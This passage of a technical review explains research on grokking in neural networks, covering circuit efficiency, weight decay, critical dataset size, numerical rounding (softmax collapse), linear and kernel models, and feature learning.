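All these analyses started from knowledge of the task. Researchers looked for waves because addition on a circle solves the problem, and they could recognise a generalising neuron by its periodic weights. On a task without known features, Doshi and colleagues could not use the IPR to decide which neurons to delete, and Swaroop would have no template for a rebuilt model. Fourier features for numbers also appear in language models, but researchers there are also studying arithmetic and know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took much manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task.

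The account is incomplete even for modular arithmetic. Gromov's network reached about 97% test accuracy on a² + b² + ab, but with a large gap between training and test loss. Gromov took this to mean that the network had missed some of the right features. Its test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b never rose above 1%, and the transformer trained by Power and colleagues also failed on that function. Gromov knew of no way to predict which functions a given architecture will generalise on.

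Manning-Coe and colleagues ran a direct test outside arithmetic by training image networks to decide whether a 16 × 16 grid of up and down spins, a simple model of a magnet, was in an ordered or a disordered phase. The useful feature is the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Networks that grokked and networks that learned steadily both came to encode it. In modular addition, they saw the features develop during the delay, as Nanda and colleagues had, but in the magnet task they found no sign of development before accuracy rose. Either the feature formed abruptly or their measures missed its early stages. It is hard to tell which without a full account of the circuit, such as the one for modular addition.

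## How data size and weight decay decide between memorising and generalising

Reverse engineering can identify the solution a network has learned, but not why training arrived at it. To investigate why, researchers keep the task fixed and vary the amount of data, the weight decay, the size of the network or the precision of its arithmetic.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training does after a network has fitted its examples. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once every training answer is right, multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 raises those probabilities and lowers the loss. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay pulls them down. The total loss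 is

cross-entropy + (α/2)·‖θ‖²,

where α is the strength of the decay and ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both of which fit the training set. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces scores of a given size with a smaller weight norm. Weakening the less efficient circuit and strengthening the other can reduce the weight decay penalty while leaving the cross-entropy unchanged. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total loss long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

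On this account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct on the training examples but confidently wrong elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the answer. Test loss fell late when the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. It never fell when the correct table was less efficient, and it fell without delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

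The circuit that needs the smaller weight norm does not always take over completely. In the simulation, giving a table strength w requires a weight norm of w^(1/κ)·P, where P is its norm at full strength and κ plays the role of the number of layers. If κ is at least 2, the total loss is lowest when the table with the smallest P has all the strength. If κ is below 2, it is lowest when each table's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation uses κ = 1.2 and a memorising table that needs twice the norm of the correct table, so the correct table ends up eight times as strong.

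### The critical dataset size

A generalising circuit already answers a new training example correctly, so adding the example requires no extra weight norm. A memorising circuit needs more weight norm to store the new answer. For a very small training set, memorising should require less weight norm than generalising. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

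Suppose, using invented numbers, that the memorising circuit needs a squared weight norm of 0.5 per training example to score the right answers above the wrong ones by a given margin, and that the generalising circuit needs 600 in total to reach the same margin.

| Training examples | Memorising circuit | Generalising circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
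| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | Generalising |

Doubling the weight decay strength α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays at 1,200. The theory therefore predicts that, as long as α is above zero, its value affects how long grokking takes but not which circuit the network ends up using.

Varma and colleagues measured how much weight norm memorising and generalising each require by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and kept the runs in which the Fourier solution contributed over 95% of the size of the answer scores. For scores of a given size, the memorising networks needed more weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same amount at every dataset size. The amount also varied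 greatly with the random seed, and some memorising networks needed less weight norm than some generalising ones.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicts that a network that already generalises should lose test accuracy if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising those examples takes smaller weights than generalising. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on a subset. The networks kept their high accuracy on the pairs left out when the subset was large, but their accuracy dropped to almost zero when the subset was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold. This threshold was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay. They also found ungrokking on many other modular and permutation tasks.

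This is good evidence for the efficiency argument because the experimenters only removed examples. Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, but this network had no new task to learn, and its generalising circuit still fitted every remaining example. The effective theory of number embeddings, which also has a critical amount of data, does not predict ungrokking by itself. Evenly spaced embeddings also satisfy every constraint from a smaller training set, so minimising the effective loss would not change them.

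Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. Its test accuracy would then rise late and only partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one example reached 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 pairs rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect it had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn.

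Semi-grokking is weaker support than ungrokking, since the theory is also consistent with one circuit winning outright in every run. The experiments also show that the critical size depends on whether the network has already generalised. Networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already generalised stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds.

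### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for competing circuits among the neurons of a network trained on sparse parity. Three of the task's 40 coordinates determined the label, and the network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 training examples. Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first, to find the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the full network.

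This set of neurons shrank by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. It ended with six neurons in three of five runs and eight in the other two. The incoming weights of these neurons grew rapidly just before test accuracy rose, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. The total weight norm can therefore fall even as weights grow in the part of the network that generalises.

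A network can compute the parity of three coordinates with eight neurons, one to detect each possible pattern. Merrill and colleagues also designed a version with six, and suggest that the trained networks use something similar, but they did not verify this. A four-neuron design also exists, but training did not find it. The researchers believe that the growth in weights caused the takeover, but they observed the growth and did not block it to see whether the network would still generalise.

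The circuit that dominates early may do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy before grokking was well above chance and matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

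### Moving among solutions that fit perfectly

The efficiency argument compares two finished circuits but does not describe how a network moves from one to the other. Musat (2025) studies this transition in *The Geometry of Grokking*, starting with a model small enough to solve by hand. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example perfectly, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right answer for every sum.

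With squared error and a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), gradient descent in very small steps gives

d(w₁ + w₂)/dt = −4(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − 2λ(w₁ + w₂)

d(w₂ − w₁)/dt = −2λ(w₂ − w₁).

For λ = 0.01, the sum of the weights settles at a rate of about 4, and their difference shrinks at a rate of 0.02, which is 200 times slower. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly move close to (0, 2), which fits the example without being addition. They then slide slowly towards (1, 1), keeping the training error close to zero, while the sum of their squares falls from 4 to 2. Halving λ doubles the time this takes. (The model has no features to learn, and similar delays occur in ridge regression.)

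Weight decay helps here because addition happens to be the solution with the smallest weight norm. If the intended rule were 2x₂, then with the same example, the model would first reach the right weights, (0, 2), and weight decay would then move it away from them.

For networks trained with squared error, Musat proved a similar result in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak decay. Close to the set of weights with zero training loss, the gradient of the loss points almost straight towards or away from the set. The loss therefore keeps the network near the set, and only weight decay moves it along the set, in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir independently reached a very similar result.

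This explains how features can improve after the training error has vanished. Let W₁ be the first layer of a two-layer network, Y the matrix of target answers, and K the matrix of similarities between the hidden activations for the training inputs. If the readout is always the smallest one that fits, then the first layer minimises

λ‖W₁‖² + λ·Tr(Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term is λ times the squared norm of the readout. It is small when the answers lie along patterns with large eigenvalues, the property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. Weight decay thus favours features from which a small readout can produce the training answers.

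Musat tested the idea by simulating only the embeddings of a network for addition modulo 37. The simulation computed the optimal readout directly at every step, so the training error was always zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, by which time the embeddings had formed circles of Fourier features. The delay must come from the features, since the readout was always optimal. But ordinary training does not keep the readout optimal, and the theory does not cover cross-entropy loss.

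Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, nevertheless found a similar dependence on weight decay λ when training a two-layer transformer with cross-entropy on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy on addition reached 90%.

| Weight decay | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 |
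| 0.1 | 97,967 |
| 0 | Not reached |

As weight decay falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the number of steps rises roughly in inverse proportion, as in the two-weight example. The runs without decay lasted between 50,000 and 250,000 steps, so they do not rule out generalisation much later.

### Model size and the race between two speeds

Efficiency helps explain which solution training eventually favours, but whether generalisation is delayed depends on which solution the network learns first, and this changes with the network's size. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that grokking begins only in networks larger than the minimum size needed to memorise the training set.

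Researchers trained small transformers on half the table for division modulo p, using ten primes from 97 to 139. By training similar networks on random labels, they estimated that each weight can store about 0.785 bits. The answers to half the table for p = 97 amount to about 31,000 bits, so a network needs roughly 39,000 weights to memorise them. Networks somewhat larger than this still generalised without any delay.

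Song and Ye then measured two times for each network size. The memorising time is the number of epochs needed to fit as many random labels as there are training examples. The generalising time is the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on the hidden half of the real table. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorising sped up more steeply, so beyond a certain size networks memorised faster than they generalised. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found, using random labels for the whole table modulo 113, that larger networks can also store more.

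Song and Ye compared the size at which the two times are equal with the smallest size at which all ten random seeds showed a delay. Ranking the ten primes by either size gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size 32% smaller than predicted. The size at which the two times are equal predicted the onset better than storage capacity alone.

Larger primes slow memorising because they give the network more examples to memorise. Formulas fitted to the ten primes predicted that above about p = 168, no network size would grok with every seed. Song and Ye still found sizes that did at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The formulas therefore predicted the trend correctly but put the limit somewhat too low. The size of the error changes with the training settings, and results for different network depths and starting scales were inconclusive.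 A network may also memorise part of the table while it learns the rule, so the generalising time does not measure a process separate from memorising.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency argument is that some networks grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run, and Gromov used none when training networks with plain gradient descent. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it.

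Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks often fail to grok without weight decay, and traced the failure to rounding errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Once the right answer's score leads the others by about 16, the other terms are too small to change this sum, and the right answer's probability rounds to exactly 1. The loss for that example is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

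Networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, began to generalise when given enough data, then stopped when Softmax Collapse set in. Using 64-bit arithmetic delayed the collapse and allowed test accuracy to rise further. When the networks were trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse came before any progress on the test pairs. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a slower-growing function called StableMax allowed the same networks to generalise without any regularisation.

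The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Efficiency can still improve when the norm rises, because it is a ratio and the scores can grow faster than the norm. Prieto and colleagues cite a theorem by Lyu and Li on networks in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies all the scores by a power of that constant. Once such a network fits its training data perfectly, gradient descent tends to increase the lead of the right answer relative to the weight norm. This is close to the effect that Varma and colleagues proposed, though rounding errors can stop it early.

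Rounding explains why learning stops, but Prieto and colleagues explain the delay separately. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the gradient points largely along the existing weights, so following it makes the scores larger and lowers the loss without changing any answers. When they removed this part of the gradient at every step, the networks generalised without first overfitting. They argue that weight decay works mainly by opposing the same growth in scores. Squared error has a target value for each score, so the loss does not keep falling as the scores grow. This may be why many examples of grokking without decay use squared error and shallow networks.

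StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding errors. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the calculation to give accurate gradients for the ordinary loss. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both reached about 61% test accuracy. The standard version then hit the rounding limit and fell to 23%, while the corrected one rose to 85%. Rounding can do harm even with weight decay. For addition modulo 31 with weight decay, accuracy was 94% with the standard calculation and 100% with the corrected one.

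In other networks, rounding errors may help to cause grokking. Thilak and colleagues observed in 2022 that networks trained without weight decay can have sudden spikes in training loss, called slingshots, that coincide with jumps in test accuracy. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that switching only the loss calculation to 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes. Without that change, the right answer's gradient rounds to zero while the gradients for the wrong answers do not, and this imbalance makes the weights drift. By the time the missing gradient returns, the Adam optimiser, which scales its steps according to recent gradients, has become so sensitive that it takes a huge step.

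Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on what else controls the size of the weights. In networks that rescale their activations before the output layer and have no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which in effect lowers the learning rate and can help. In networks with neither rescaling nor weight decay, a spike can destroy what the network has learned, as in the fall to 23%. Some reports of grokking without weight decay may therefore depend on a numerical fault. However, the reports that used squared error do not involve the softmax, and the StableMax runs generalised without the fault. Weight decay is thus a reliable way to favour the generalising solution, but not the only one.

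### Features and readout change together

These experiments show that training conditions can determine whether a network generalises, but most do not separate the effect on the features from the effect on the readout. Weight decay usually acts on every layer, so stronger decay might improve the embeddings, shrink a readout that had memorised the examples, or both. In the small addition model of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, decay on the decoder mattered, while decay on the embeddings made little difference. Musat's formula contains a penalty on each layer, and the penalty on the readout also changes the features.

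The same problem affects measurements of efficiency. Varma and colleagues compared the weight norms of whole networks, so a generalising circuit's low norm could come from small embeddings or from features that allow a small readout. Removing training examples also changes the gradients for every layer.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot input vector for each number with a random 14-digit binary code, and training and test accuracy on modular addition then rose together without regularisation. They attribute this to the shorter codes being harder to memorise. However, the change also cut the network's input from 226 values to 28, leaving far fewer weights in the first layer, so the experiment does not show whether the new code or the smaller layer removed the delay between training and test accuracy.

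## Simple models that separate late generalisation from feature learning

Late generalisation is not by itself a sign of feature learning. In most of the networks described so far, accuracy on new inputs rose late and the features changed during the delay, but some models simple enough to solve on paper generalise late with features that never change. Other models learn features without being neural networks, and these help to isolate what the features contribute.

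### A delay in a linear model

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) analyses a model with no hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Fixed "teacher" weights T determine the correct outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the "student" weights S to match those outputs on m random examples, each with d independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1. The representation is the raw input, so no features can change.

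Both errors depend on the difference D = S − T. The training error is the average of (D·x)² over the m examples, and the expected error on new inputs is |D|². They differ because a finite sample does not vary equally in every direction. In a direction where the training inputs have variance ν, gradient descent with learning rate η shrinks D in proportion to e^(−2ηνt). Averaging over directions gives

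training error ≈ average of ν·e^(−4ηνt)

test error ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt).

Gradient descent corrects the directions with small ν last. The training error weights each direction by ν, so these directions barely affect it, but they count fully towards the test error. The test error therefore falls later than the training error.

The size of the lag depends on the ratio r = d/m. When r is below 1, the test error late in training is larger than the training error by a factor of about 1/(1 − √r)², which is 2 for r = 0.1 and 380 for r = 0.9. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. For a very strict threshold, the delay between training accuracy and test accuracy reaching 95% is about

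log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With η = 0.01, this comes to 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 steps for r = 0.9. When r is above 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and without weight decay the test error never reaches zero.

The model's training and test errors fall smoothly, even when its test accuracy jumps. The jump appears because accuracy depends only on whether an error has passed a threshold. Levi and colleagues therefore regard grokking in their model as an artefact of how they measure accuracy.

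A delay can also occur without an adjustable threshold. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier without weight decay, using the sign of its output to assign the class. At first, all the training examples influence the classifier's bias. Later, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate, and if most of them belong to one class, they push the boundary away from its best position. The bias stays bounded while the other weights keep growing, so its effect eventually fades. But the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, so recovery is slow.

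### Ridge regression and the 1/λ delay

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the full sequence of events in grokking can occur with fixed features. Their model is f(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ is a fixed list of N features and training changes only the weights θ. The training loss is the squared error plus a penalty (λ/2)|θ|², as in ridge regression. Some set of weights θ* on the same features gives the right answer for every input. The theorem describes three stages:

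1. The training error falls below a chosen level ε by step t₁ and stays there.
2. The test error remains above a level c, which is at least ε, until step t₂.
3. The test error eventually falls below ε for good.

This happens with high probability if there are enough examples, sufficiently more features than examples, and a small enough λ. The upper bound on t₁ does not depend on λ, but the lower bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so reducing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

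The reason is the same as in Musat's two-weight example. With m examples, at least N − m directions of θ do not affect any training output, so only weight decay acts on them. It multiplies the component of θ along these directions by 1 − ηλ at each step, so shrinking that component by a given factor takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ).

For example, suppose there are 100 training examples and 1,000 features, each with variance 1/1,000, and the right answer is always zero. The starting weights are random with variance 1, η is 1 and λ is 0.0001. The data do not constrain the weights in at least 900 directions, and the random starting values in those directions contribute about 0.9 to the test error. Weight decay takes about 22,500 steps to reduce this contribution to 0.01, whereas the training error reaches 0.01 in a few hundred.

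With small λ, the weights end up close to the smallest ones that fit the training set. Training from zero weights without decay would also reach that solution, with no random starting values to erase. The delay in generalisation is therefore the time weight decay takes to remove the effect of a poor starting point.

Passing the test threshold may require little learning. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues gave θ* a length of 1, so the squared correct answers averaged only 0.001. Both error thresholds were 0.01, so a model that always outputs zero would pass. With 100 examples and 1,000 equally variable features, the model could recover only about a tenth of θ*, measured by squared length. Late generalisation in these runs therefore consisted mainly of losing the random starting weights. The theorem also covers features with unequal variances, where the model may have more to learn.

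Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a small neural network to output zero, and the two times depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way. The transformer that learned addition and multiplication together also took roughly twice as long when weight decay was halved. Fixed features can produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from it whether weight decay improved that transformer's features or only removed leftover weights.

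### Fixed Fourier features with too many frequencies

Fixed features can also lead to a model that never generalises, even if one of them is exactly the right one. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, trained a linear readout to compute a − b modulo 97. Each feature is a wave

e^(2πi(ja + kb)/97),

where j and k are whole numbers between −M and M, which gives (2M + 1)² features. The target is the single wave with j = 1 and k = −1, so a readout that used only this feature would answer every question correctly. The training set contained 3,763 of the 9,409 pairs, and λ was 0.01. The table gives the highest held-out accuracy during training, averaged over three random seeds.

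| Number of features | Features per training example | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,369 | 0.36 | 0.999 |
| 1,849 | 0.49 | 0.992 |
| 2,401 | 0.64 | 0.912 |
| 3,249 | 0.86 | 0.506 |
| 4,225 | 1.12 | 0.185 |
| 6,561 | 1.74 | 0.066 |

Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.07 as Kam and colleagues added irrelevant frequencies, and no run memorised first and generalised later. The fall began while there were still fewer features than examples. When they zeroed all but the 1,089 lowest-frequency features in the set of 4,225, accuracy returned to 1.000 with every seed. A feature that is always zero cannot affect the output, so this is much the same as using a smaller set, but it does show that the number of weights alone was not the problem.

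Their error formula explains the damage. Let G be the matrix of average products between pairs of features over the training examples, with eigenvalues μᵢ. Let cᵢ² be the share of the target wave that lies along the i-th eigenvector, so that the shares add up to 1. Once training has converged, the error over the whole table is

E = Σᵢ (λ/(μᵢ + λ))² cᵢ².

Different waves are uncorrelated over the whole table. If they were also uncorrelated over the training set, every μᵢ would be 1 and the error would be about 0.0001. But the training set is a sample, so the waves overlap by chance. The squared overlap between the target and one irrelevant wave averages about 0.00016. These squared overlaps add up to 0.17 with 1,089 features and 0.67 with 4,225.

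As the overlaps increase, more of the target falls in directions with small μᵢ. A quarter of the error in a direction remains when μᵢ = λ, and all of it remains when μᵢ = 0. At least 462 of the eigenvalues must be zero, because there are 4,225 features and only 3,763 examples. Further training does not reduce E, which is the error after training has converged. Even a moderate error can make the answer wrong, because the predicted angle must be within 1/194 of a turn of the correct one.

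Kam and colleagues present this as a limit on the theorem of Xu and colleagues, but it is not a counterexample, because the theorem also requires a minimum number of examples. For these features, that minimum grows with the square of the number of features. Ignoring constants, 4,225 features would need at least 18 million examples, far more than the table contains.

The result also holds only for the single positive weight decay that Kam and colleagues tested. They expect the delay to return as λ approaches zero, because directions with small positive μᵢ would then be learned slowly instead of being held back permanently. Their preliminary runs without weight decay are consistent with this.

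### How to recognise a delay caused by feature learning

A network can also be slow to use a feature that is available from the start. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model with one small input that always determines the label and many noise inputs. The weight on the useful input is the product of two trainable numbers, and it grows slowly when that input is small. The model first fits most of the training labels using the noise inputs, and test accuracy rises only once the weight on the useful input has grown. This delay occurs even without weight decay.

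Weight decay can prevent generalisation altogether in this model. If q is the fraction of the training labels' variation that the noise inputs cannot fit, the useful input's contribution settles at 1 − λ/(sq), or at zero if that is negative. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, q is about 0.1. For λ = 0.001, the contribution is zero when s = 0.01 but 0.9 when s = 0.1, so only the model with the larger useful input generalises. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that similar accuracy curves can have different causes.

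In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) accept that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) does not distinguish learned features from fixed ones. They found this timing in a grid of 7,560 small networks trained on addition modulo 23, and again in transformers. To identify feature learning, they look at the neural tangent kernel, which is constant for a linear readout on fixed features. A change in the kernel's pattern after the network has fitted its training set is therefore evidence of feature learning.

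Their theory explains why the kernel might keep changing. Weight decay stops the network from fitting its targets exactly. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by c^D. For a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target left unfitted along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ),

with λ measured relative to the scale of the squared-error term. Patterns that the current features represent weakly therefore keep the largest fraction of their error. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, D is 2 and the kernel K changes according to

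dK/dt = −K⁽²⁾σ − 2λK.

Here σ is the list of remaining errors and K⁽²⁾ describes how the kernel responds to them. The term −2λK shrinks the whole kernel without changing its pattern. Feature learning comes from −K⁽²⁾σ, which is zero in a linear model. Pracher and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that this term strengthens the patterns the task needs.

They list three things that distinguish their account from a delay with fixed features. One is the pattern of the kernel after fitting, which they normalised to remove the effect of overall shrinkage. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel grew stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had stopped rising for much of that time. This is direct evidence of feature learning, but it comes from a single network.

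Another is the term −K⁽²⁾σ itself. Researchers can estimate its effect along one pattern from a recorded run by adding the shrinkage due to weight decay back to the observed change in the kernel.

Finally, Pracher and colleagues tested the effect of changing the kernel early in training. They trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, they trained one network in each pair with an extra penalty that drew its kernel towards that of a network already trained on the task, then removed the penalty. These networks first reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

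The two networks in each pair had the same objective after update 3,000, so the later difference must come from what the early penalty changed. This supports a causal role for the kernel, but matching a whole kernel also changes many weights in both layers. The comparison networks had no substitute penalty, so the experiment does not rule out that the early penalty helped in some other way.

### Feature learning without a neural network

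An ordinary kernel method cannot learn features because its similarity function is fixed. The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, gets around this by updating the similarity function between fits. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that it groks modular arithmetic without any neural network or gradient descent. One version measures similarity with

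K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′) / L),

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix M determines which differences between inputs count. M starts as the identity matrix, which treats all input coordinates alike. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the kernel predictor f exactly to the training set, using the current M.
2. At each training input xᵢ, compute the matrix J(xᵢ), which lists how fast each output changes with each input coordinate.
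3. Multiply each J(xᵢ) by its transpose and average over the m training examples to get G = (1/m) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)J(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Replace M with the square root of G.

G is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the outputs depend on each input coordinate, and its other entries measure how similarly two coordinates affect the outputs. For example, if the predictor is f(x) = x₁x₂ and the input has three coordinates, each +1 or −1, the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0). Averaging its outer product over all eight possible inputs gives a G with 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the next kernel does not depend on the third coordinate. Sparse parity also requires selecting the relevant coordinates.

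On modular arithmetic with p = 61, the training error was numerically zero in every round. With a kernel based on squared products instead of distances, test accuracy stayed near zero and test error hardly changed for about eight rounds. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. The algorithm refits the predictor exactly in each round and carries only the feature matrix M forward, so the late improvement must come from the features.

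In the learned M, the block that links the coordinates of a to those of b is circulant, so its entries depend only on the difference between the two numbers (or, in a variant, on their sum). For multiplication, the pattern appears once the numbers are in the order of the powers of 2. A Fourier transform separates a circulant block into frequencies, which connects these features to the Fourier algorithm found in neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel with suitable circulant features implements that algorithm. However, the proof uses the whole table as training data and a separate matrix for each answer, so it does not explain how the method generalises from part of the table.

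The block became steadily more circulant over the first ten rounds or so, including rounds when test error did not improve. As with the progress measures for transformers, researchers had to know the final structure before they could track it.

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether this structure is enough by filling a circulant block with random numbers and keeping it fixed. An ordinary Gaussian kernel with these features generalised, and did better than the recursive feature machine that learned its own features. This is consistent with the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues, which applies only to kernels that treat all symbols alike.

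They also applied random circulant features to the inputs of two-layer neural networks trained on 17.5% of the table. These networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, whereas networks with one-hot inputs did not reach it within 3,000. Prieto and colleagues had also removed the delay by changing how the inputs were encoded, but their encoding made the first layer much smaller. The circulant features kept the number of inputs the same, so this improvement is better evidence that the representation itself matters.

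Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can rely on weight norms, efficient circuits or a switch from the fixed-feature regime to the feature-learning regime. Their kernel method shows the same delay, although its features improve gradually from the start and it has no network weights to decay. Those explanations may still be right for neural networks, where the delay can have more than one cause. The kernel method also retains some bias towards small solutions, since each exact kernel fit is the smallest one under the current similarity function.

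### A symmetry that blocks generalisation

A model that learns features may not learn the right ones. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained recursive feature machines on 3,660 of the 3,721 cells in the addition table modulo 61, leaving out only the 61 doubles, such as 5 + 5. Test accuracy on the doubles was 0%.

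This training set is symmetric, because it contains b + a whenever it contains a + b. When Tomàs and colleagues moved a single random training example to the test set, accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose to 98%. With the kernel based on squared products, accuracy reached 62% after they moved 100 examples and 91% after 200. Moving examples in mirror-image pairs, which preserves the symmetry, did not help either kernel in a similar experiment modulo 53.

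The learned matrices suggest why. When the training set was symmetric, their main structure corresponded to swapping a and b. The method had learned that a + b equals b + a, which doesn't help with doubles (a + a) because swapping the two numbers changes nothing.

Tomàs and colleagues confirmed this by starting from such a matrix and training on a random half of the table modulo 29. The resulting predictor was correct on exactly the test cells whose mirror image was in the training set.

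These findings about kernel methods are experimental, and Tomàs and colleagues leave a proof to future work. They also found that breaking the symmetry of the data is not always necessary. When they kept the symmetric training set but started from a matrix that encoded a different symmetry, accuracy on the doubles was 100%.

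## Measuring features and readout during training

Some measures need only the labels of the examples, unlike the progress measures for modular addition, which require knowing the finished circuit. Researchers can use these label-based measures to track the features and readout of any classifier step by step, and compare when each changes with when test accuracy rises.

### A late switch from fixed to learned features

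Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that networks grok when they start in the fixed-feature regime and leave it late. Such a network first fits its training set with its initial features, as a kernel method would, and generalises only once its features have changed. They studied this in a network with one hidden layer and a fixed readout:

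f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ g(wᵢ·x), where g(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Here N is the number of hidden units, wᵢ contains the incoming weights of unit i, α scales the output, and ε sets the strength of the quadratic part. The target, y = ½(β·x)², depends on a single direction β in a D-dimensional input. If w̄ is the average of the wᵢ and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, then

f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

The network is exactly right when w̄ is zero and αεM equals ββᵀ.

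At the start of training, M is close to the identity matrix, so the features favour no direction. The initial neural tangent kernel has much larger eigenvalues for linear functions (1/D) than for quadratic ones (of order 1/D²). The network therefore first fits the training examples partly with a linear function, although the target has no linear part, and its test error rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, M starts to align with β, the linear part shrinks and the test error falls. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm grew during the run.

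Raising the output scale α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training set, so the features barely change before the training error is small. With very large α, the network ended near the poor solution that a fixed kernel would give.

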